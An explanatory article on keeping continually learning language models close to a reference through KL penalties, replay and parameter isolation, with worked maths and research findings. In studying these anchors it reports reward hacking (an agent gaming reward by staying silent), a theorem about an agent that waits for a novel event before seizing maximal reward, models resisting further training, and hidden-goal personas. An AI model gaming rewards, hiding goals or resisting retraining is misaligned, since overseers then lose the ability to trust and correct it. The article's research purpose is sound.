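# KL penalties, replay and parameter isolation as anchors for continually learning language models

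## Pretraining on human text and learning after deployment

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it in documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. A model that has only been pretrained is a base model, and the probabilities it gives to possible continuations of a text are its pretrained prior. Because people wrote most of the documents, the prior largely reflects how people explain things, quarrel, tell stories and talk to one another.

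Predicting text well requires some understanding of its subject as well as of word order. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and then starts on a worked solution. A network can continue it correctly only if it has some grasp of long multiplication. Stories require a similar understanding of people. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda hopes that her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and David writes a lukewarm reference. To produce that plot, the network needs some representation of what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas.

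### What post-training changes

Base models continue documents rather than answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the difference with two open models. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

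Post-training means all training after pretraining, and it has two main methods. In imitation training, developers collect example conversations with good answers and train the model to predict their next tokens, as in pretraining, which makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a scoring system rates them. The scorer may be a second network trained on human judgements of which answer is better, or an automatic check that a sum is correct or a program runs. The update then raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of low-scoring ones. Both methods start from the base model's probabilities and adjust them, but reinforcement learning will almost never reward an answer that the model almost never produces, whereas imitation training can teach such an answer by including it in the examples.

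Researchers disagree about how much of the finished model comes from the base. On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, went from an average of 35 to 48 on a set of benchmarks when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But Lambert expects the elicitation view to stay correct only for light post-training, and heavy post-training is growing. DeepSeek R1, which popularised reinforcement learning on checkable problems, used about 147,000 GPU-hours for that stage, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base. Leading developers have since increased that share.

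### A character drawn from human text

The same dispute arises over character, meaning the stable traits, values and manner that a model shows as an assistant. The persona selection model is the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a dialogue with a user. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, describes post-training as fleshing out this character while "not fundamentally changing its nature".

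Some of the support for the persona selection model comes from odd training results. When researchers trained models to slip security holes into code that users had asked for in good faith, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious person might write such code unprompted, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable in general. The same training examples no longer have this broad effect when the user openly asks for insecure code. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *the persona selection model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily, since most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. That objection is fair for this result but has less force against another, in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to answer as if it were living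 in the nineteenth century, in a United States of 38 states. The commenter conceded that this result was harder to spin.

Evidence from inside the networks is less open to reinterpretation. Researchers can isolate a persona vector, a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and strengthen the trait by adding the vector as the network runs. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such vectors from early checkpoints of base models and found that they still steered the fully post-trained versions. So the network's means of expressing a trait survives post-training, although post-training does change how strongly the Assistant shows the trait.

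Post-training also changes how the model predicts text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model put 88 percent on "heads" and 1 percent on "tails", even though it was predicting the user's words. Across many variants of the test, the base model stayed near even odds. This is hard to reconcile with the strict view that post-training only selects which character the predictor plays and leaves the predictor itself unchanged.

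People who accept the hypothesis have a practical reason to want models to stay near the prior. If dangerous behaviour comes from a human-like character, its causes should be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and the network should represent deceit by the Assistant much as it represents deceit by people in its training documents. Auditors would then know roughly what to look for and would have plenty of human text on which to calibrate their tools. They would not have this help with networks trained by reinforcement learning from a random start, such as those that taught themselves chess and Go, because those networks had no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account describes even present models, and they think much larger post-training could weaken it.

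However, staying close to human text does not guarantee that a model will be good, because the text includes villains and stories about murderous machines. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", the stock example from writing about AI catastrophe. Staying close to the base model can also conflict with staying close to the finished assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which models resisted further training and slid back towards tendencies from pretraining. Such a slide would bring a model closer to the base model but could undo its safety training.

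It is uncertain how well early tendencies last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly, then trained both with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The two copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but the average difference had disappeared on tests in which the models acted as agents. This counts against the hope that a disposition trained into a model before reinforcement learning will persist on its own. The result is weaker evidence about traits learned in pretraining itself, because the documents came after pretraining and were few compared with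 a full pretraining corpus.

### Learning in the weights and learning in notes

A commercial model normally stops learning before it is deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Users then interact with the same fixed weights that the evaluators tested, until the developer releases a new version. Continual learning removes the freeze by making lasting updates to the system during deployment.

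*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives a compact formal statement. At step n a system has weights θₙ and a stored state sₙ outside the weights, and some experience eₙ arrives. An update rule U turns the three into a new pair:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The stored state consists of notes, memory files, saved procedures and anything else the surrounding software keeps and later adds to the model's input. In many current agents only this state changes, so θₙ₊₁ = θₙ. A long context lets the model take in a large amount of text at once, but it also leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends with the session unless something stores it. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats memory, skills and weights as parts of one subject. The three techniques in the following sections act on weights, however, so "continual learning" will mean weight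 updates unless otherwise stated.

An engineer can remove a harmful lesson stored in a document by deleting the document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one from a model's weights, where it is mixed with everything else the model has learned.

Notes have limits as a substitute for weight updates. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and agent software on ladders of related professional tasks, all with frozen weights, and the best cleared 47.7 percent of the 600 levels even with feedback and a second try. That leaves room for improvement, but the test doesn't show whether weight updates would help, since no system made any. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) made a more direct comparison, testing prompt-based methods, imitation, reinforcement learning and context compression under one protocol. Reinforcement learning on fresh experience adapted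 best when facts changed, although noisy rewards disrupted it. Compressing the context saved computation but did little for learning new tasks. Developers therefore have a reason to move towards weight updates, and a few products already make them from everyday use.

The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills when it is trained on something new. Researchers described in 1989 how successive rounds of training change the same weights, so that later rounds overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones. Drift is a broader term for any change in a model's behaviour from an earlier version, whether or not it loses a skill.

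### Measuring distance between two models

To limit drift, one has to measure it, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same set of outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is a sum over all outcomes x. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of x's probability under P to its probability under the other distribution, weighted by its probability under P. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, and the divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

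Suppose that a borderline request can have only two outcomes: the model refuses or it complies. An earlier version, the reference, refuses 90 percent of the time. After some updates the new version refuses 50 percent of the time. Taking the new model as P,

KL(new‖reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

Swap the two and the answer changes:

KL(reference‖new) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

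This dependence on order is one reason why KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. If the reference had complied only once in a thousand times, the same move to even odds would have given a KL(new‖reference) of 2.76 nats. If instead the reference refused 90 percent of the time, as before, and the new model stopped complying altogether, KL(new‖reference) would be only 0.105 nats, while KL(reference‖new) would be infinite. KL(new‖reference) therefore penalizes the new model heavily for taking up behaviour that the reference hardly ever showed, but only lightly for dropping behaviour that was already uncommon.

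A language model's possible outputs are whole passages of text, and there are far too many to sum over to calculate the KL divergence exactly. Lambert describes the usual shortcut, which is to generate samples from the new model, compute the log probability of each sample under both models, and average the differences. This estimate measures the difference between the models only on the prompts used to generate the samples, and could be very different for other prompts.

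### Four things that can stay close

"Staying close to the original model" can therefore mean several things. The model's outputs on a given set of prompts can stay close to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. The model can keep its skills, meaning it still passes the tests it used to pass. Its weights can stay near their old values. It can also keep its character, showing the same traits, values and manner in situations that no test covered.

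None of these guarantees all the others. For example, renumbering the units inside one layer of a network, and moving their connections with them, changes many entries in the table of weights but leaves every output identical.

A more worrying hypothetical case comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. CodeBot is a coding assistant whose weights update as users accept or reject its suggestions. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons, such as security testing. Over thousands of exchanges, CodeBot refuses less and less. Suppose its developer reruns the original programming tests every month and sees the same scores, and also finds a small KL divergence on ordinary programming requests. CodeBot has kept its skills, but its character has changed on prompts that the developer does not check.

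An anchor is any technique meant to limit drift from an earlier model, and three kinds dominate the research. A KL penalty reduces reward during training in proportion to the model's KL divergence from a frozen reference model. Replay mixes old training data, or substitute text, into the new training. Parameter isolation confines new learning to added or selected weights and keeps the others fixed. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, describes the common form, in which developers freeze the original weights and add new ones for each task. KL penalties act on the model's outputs, replay on its training data, and parameter isolation on its weights. None of them targets character directly, so they can preserve it only indirectly. Would that indirect effect last through open-ended updates, and would developers keep the anchors in place if loosening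 them made a model more capable?

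## How a KL penalty ties a model to a reference model

A KL penalty changes the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, let π_ref(y|x) be the reference model's probability for the same answer, and let r(x,y) be the reward that the answer earns. For each prompt, training looks for the π that maximises

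J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over answers that the model in training generates. The developer chooses the coefficient β, which sets the price, in reward, of each nat of divergence. In practice the training program estimates the divergence from samples, subtracting β · [ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each answer it generates. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference loses 2.3β.

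According to Lambert, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned from example conversations, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. It is rarely the base model, so the penalty preserves the pretrained prior only to the extent that earlier post-training left it intact.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues used this objective in 2017 to fine-tune models that generate sequences, under the name "conservative fine-tuning". Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models and human preferences in 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, helped make it standard. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the objective's solution, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered, to statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

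### The solution and a two-answer example

The objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of every answer as a free variable, on condition that the probabilities sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

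r(y) − β · [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

so ln π(y) equals ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The best possible model under this objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. No other model does as well, because J(π) equals β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses in its study of forgetting. Training can affect only the KL term, which reaches zero only when π equals π*.

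Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers:

π*(B)/π*(A) = [π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] · exp([r(B) − r(A)]/β)

Suppose the reference model gives answer A probability 0.99 and answer B probability 0.01, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The optimal policy depends on β as follows.

| β | Factor multiplying the odds of B | Probability of B at the optimum | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
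| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.01 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 | 2.1 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.996 | 4.6 nats |

When the penalty coefficient β is 1, the model stays very close to the reference, but when β is 0.1, it almost never gives an answer that the reference gave 99% of the time. The penalty's effect depends on the difference in reward divided by β. Doubling every reward therefore loosens the penalty exactly as much as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

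The penalty is also bounded. The KL divergence is largest when all the probability moves to B, where it is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, however long training continues. At β = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.46, less than half the reward. This maximum grows only slowly as B becomes rarer under the reference. If the reference had given B a probability of one in a million, the maximum would be 13.8 nats, and a reward of 1 would still raise B's probability to 0.998 at β = 0.05.

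If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, that answer stays at zero whatever its reward. But a language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so the penalty rarely rules out an answer completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same property to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs, because the optimum gives every output some probability if the reference does. That property holds, but the probability can still be very small, like the 0.4 percent for answer A in the last row of the table.

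### The reference as a Bayesian prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by the strength of the evidence to give the posterior odds. Here, the reference model supplies the prior odds of two answers, and the evidence is the exponential of their difference in reward divided by β. In the example, the reward counts as evidence of 2.7 to 1 in favour of B at β = 1, and 22,026 to 1 at β = 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how to use text predictors safely, concludes that a strong penalty produces only a modest update of the pretrained model.

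The KL penalty changes which model is optimal, as well as slowing training down. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, because any probability on the second-best answer lowers the average reward. A model trained to write good stories, for example, would write a single story. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would occur even if the reward were perfect. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where outputs became less fluent or less varied. With the penalty, the optimal model spreads its probability over many answers and keeps much of the reference model's variety.

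A developer can approximate the target distribution either by adjusting the model's weights or by leaving them unchanged and filtering the reference model's samples. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

However, treating the reward as evidence is an assumption. The formula does not ensure that high-scoring answers are ones a thoughtful person would give, and a faulty reward produces a faulty posterior. The result also describes the optimum, and a real run may stop well short of it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is little help in choosing β and does not explain why average reward in experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

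### What each direction of the divergence punishes

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). It averages over the new model's answers, so it penalizes adopting behaviour that is rare in the reference much more than dropping old behaviour, as in the earlier example of refusals. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's answers, so it heavily penalizes the new model for abandoning something the reference often did.

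The direction of the penalty makes a large difference in the two-answer example. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, gives a formula for the optimum under a forward penalty. By this formula, B's probability is 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 for β of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, A keeps a probability of about 10 percent, against 0.4 percent under the reverse penalty. As β shrinks further, A's share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty but exponentially under the reverse one. The forward penalty is therefore much better at keeping old behaviour from disappearing, although at β = 1 it lets B rise further than the reverse penalty does.

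*ARMOR* (2026) looked for this weakness of the reverse KL in continued training, starting once a model had begun to exploit its reward. The researchers penalised the reverse KL and tracked both the forward and reverse KL. They found that a standard penalty did not discourage the model from losing valid kinds of answer, while a very large one (β = 1.0) resisted all change. Neither penalty produced both stable training and continued improvement. To fix this, they added anchor samples that the current model did not generate.

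The familiar rule that the forward KL preserves variety and the reverse KL destroys it does not carry over neatly to reinforcement learning, where the direction of the penalty helps to define the target itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They found that either direction tends to specify a concentrated target when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn equal rewards, both of which are common. The solution above explains this for the reverse KL. If the reference is a hundred times as likely to give one correct proof as another, and both earn the same reward, the optimum is still a hundred times as likely to give the first.

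Other researchers blame the reward term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies the loss of whole problem-solving strategies. It concludes that neither forward nor reverse KL prevents this loss, and that forward KL fails because excessive rewards overwhelm the penalty. Much of what a base model learns from human writing is a range of approaches and voices, so a penalty that allows this range to narrow only partly preserves the pretrained prior.

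### When the reward stops tracking what people want

Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to guard against faulty rewards. A reward model, the network that predicts human judgements, is most reliable on text similar to its training data. As the language model moves away from such text, it can produce answers that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality people care about falls.

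Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then trained language models to please the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that reinforcement learning followed the curve

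gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not help much. Varying its strength did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Its effect on real quality was similar to stopping the run early. They used GPT-3-series models and warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings.

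Early stopping is useful for a model that trains once. A model that keeps learning after deployment has no last step, so the penalty has to stop it from drifting further from the reference model. The penalty can do this when the reward and reference are fixed, because training then settles at π*. But each new task brings a new reward, which moves π*, possibly to a region where the reward is wrong.

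Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because choosing the best of many samples achieved a similar gain with far less KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. They noted that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL divergence only a little. Two later papers proved that this can happen.

### Near-maximal reward at a small distance

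Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a base model only imitates the people whose text it learned from. Pretraining makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖imitator) small, where the imitator is the base model and the agent is the model after reinforcement learning. These two conditions do not guarantee that KL(agent‖people) is small. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the training text does not rule it out. An agent identical to the imitator would incur no penalty, yet KL(agent‖people) would be infinite.

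Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. Any such explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never yet happened, and then predicts the pursuit of nearly maximal reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the variant loses weight only for being longer. If its program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then start pursuing nearly maximal reward, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of roughly Δ bits, even if the people in the data would never have behaved that way. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

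This is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is bad for people, as it would be if the surest way to get it were to seize control of the reward signal. The agent must also be capable enough to find such a way, and the permitted KL divergence must be large enough to allow the switch. If the clause took 1,000 bits, the switch would add at most about 693 nats of KL divergence. An allowance of 10 nats per conversation would reach that total in 70 conversations. Cohen and colleagues therefore urge developers to consider total KL divergence rather than the divergence per token.

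The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent received more reward when a second program judged the student's replies to be more positive. The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty but could not tune it. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a hard KL limit into the agent, set at 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

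With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and silent turns were so short that many of them fitted into a conversation. The agent used much of its KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no KL divergence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 percent of cases and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 percent. A 10-nat budget roughly corresponds to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations.

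The experiment supports the claim that imitators assign too much probability to simple but inhuman behaviour, and that reinforcement learning finds this behaviour. The authors acknowledge that the experiment does not show that dangerous reward-seeking is simple in the same way. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The authors' theorem also describes an imitator that nobody could build, though they argue that increasingly careful learning systems might come to resemble it.

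Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but changing the reference to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the human data assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent's KL divergence from the human demonstrators is no larger than its KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator. No one knows how to build a practical version, and the method could also rule out useful abilities that no human demonstrator has. They still argue for KL divergence over total variation distance, another common measure. Under a limit on total variation, an agent would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if its reference were a perfect copy of the demonstrators.

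### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, trace the problem to rare but extremely large errors in the reward. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the real value of an answer and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. They prove that if X is heavy-tailed, some models achieve arbitrarily high measured reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but no more real value than the reference model.

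Suppose that under the reference model, the chance of a reward error above x is 1/x³ for large x. If a new model raises the chance of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent, its average reward rises by at least 10 and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the chance of errors above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000, its average reward again rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Such a model would behave like its reference almost all the time, and the exceptions would barely raise the average KL divergence.

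The result is more favourable when errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of real value. If real value also has no upper limit, a weak enough penalty allows models with arbitrarily high real value. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although those for one set of random sequences were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have diverged from the reference model by 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward.

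These findings make the heavy-tailed failure look unlikely for the tested reward models, though a stronger search might find more extreme strings. Bounded rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rule it out. But a bounded reward can still be wrong, and the two-answer example shows how far a reward of 1 can move a model when β is small. Bounds can also introduce errors. For example, if a trading system's reward is bounded, losses past the bound carry no extra penalty, however large.

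The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of true quality is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell, which should not happen if both assumptions hold. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers which fool a reward model tend to be worse in other ways, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

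Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a remedy that does not keep the model close to a reference. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the model changes the reward a lot. They therefore penalise the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions where the reward is more often accurate. This outperformed a KL penalty in their tests with reward models, rule-based mathematics rewards and language-model judges. Their theory assumes continuous actions rather than discrete tokens, and it does not rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. The method is also not an anchor, because it lets the model move any distance from its starting point as long as the reward stays reliable.

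### Holding only the correct answers in place

A full KL penalty has another cost, which arises even when the reward is accurate: it holds the reference's mistakes in place along with its skills. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization*, the source of the forward-KL formula above, makes this precise by splitting the forward KL into three parts. Let q be the reference's probability of answering correctly and z the new model's. Then

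KL(π_ref‖π) = KL(q‖z) + q · KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − q) · KL(π_ref⁻‖π⁻)

where KL(q‖z) compares the two models' chances of being right, the plus signs mark the distributions over correct answers only, and the minus signs mark those over wrong answers. The KL(q‖z) part pulls the new model's accuracy back towards the reference's. If the reference is sometimes wrong, the paper proves, the best model under a full penalty in either direction is also sometimes wrong, for any β above zero. In the two-answer example, with B as the correct answer, this correctness gap is the probability that remains on A.

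Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL) keeps only the part of the penalty that compares correct answers. The optimal model under CoKL always answers correctly and divides its probability among correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. However, the gap CoKL removes can be very small: under a reverse penalty, it was 0.4 percent in the example at β = 0.1, and it shrinks exponentially as β falls further. The proof also assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts.

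The researchers relaxed that assumption in the main experiments. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, on mathematics and then on general chat. During the chat stage, they applied each penalty only to a stored set of up to 512 mathematics prompts, using the model from the end of the mathematics stage as the reference. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests, followed by a chat score from a reward model.

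| Method | 0.6B: maths / chat | 1.7B: maths / chat | 4B: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
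| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

The smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability without a penalty and kept most of it with any of the penalties shown. CoKL kept about as much as the other forward methods and learned chat slightly better, but at 4 billion parameters its lead over forward KL on correct answers was negligible. The reverse penalty did worst, and at the largest size it left the model weaker at mathematics than training without a penalty did. Tuning may explain some of that, because the researchers chose β for every baseline on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and reused it at the other sizes.

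Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, the forward methods train the model on stored answers that the reference gave to old problems, so they are closely related to replay. This difference may matter more than the choice of formula. When the researchers removed the part of CoKL that uses those answers, almost all of its benefit for mathematics disappeared.

CoKL also needs a verifier that can mark answers right or wrong. Such verifiers exist for mathematics, but not for honesty, warmth or the tone of a refusal. Even with a verifier, CoKL doesn't protect any feature of the answers marked wrong, including whether the model expresses uncertainty in them.

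## Whether closeness on new tasks protects behaviour elsewhere

A KL penalty measures change only on the prompts used in training. When a developer trains a model on chemistry questions, the penalty would stay the same even if the model completely changed how it comforts a grieving user or responds to a request for malware.

A language model uses the same weights for every answer, so training it on chemistry can also change its answers on other subjects. Only experiments can show whether a small divergence on the new prompts goes with small changes on other prompts. Three research groups have studied this since 2025, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

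### Divergence on the new task as a predictor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared imitation training with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B, which controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning on the language models used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each against the rest. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, the researchers retested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, ranging from common sense to programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

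Because results depend on settings such as the learning rate, the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. Under reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. Under imitation training, old skills declined as the new one improved, most sharply in mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, also lost old skills when trained by imitation on chemistry.

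To find the cause, they built a toy problem that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any label of the right parity, and its accuracy on clothing fell. When they plotted this drop in accuracy against KL(original‖new) on the digits, runs from both training methods lay on a single curve, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. The same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71 in the language models.

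Other measures explained less in the toy problem. The opposite direction, KL(new‖original), which the usual penalty uses, came close at 93 percent. The total size of the weight changes explained only 34 percent.

The researchers then tested this explanation directly. For each digit image, they calculated the always-correct labelling closest to the original network's guesses and trained the network to imitate it. This network forgot less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation training is therefore not harmful when the answers to imitate are close to what the network already does.

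Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the old model unaided, because it is on-policy, meaning that it trains on outputs sampled from the current model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. Rewarding all correct answers equally tends to remove the wrong ones and leave the correct ones in their old proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. The new model's KL divergence from the old one is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Imitating a teacher who always writes the second answer would achieve the same score, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats.

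Shenfeld and colleagues prove that basic reinforcement learning with such a reward reaches the always-correct model nearest to the starting model, under conditions that real neural networks do not fully meet. The KL-penalised optimum approaches the same model as β shrinks towards zero, so on-policy training without a penalty can act as if it had a weak one.

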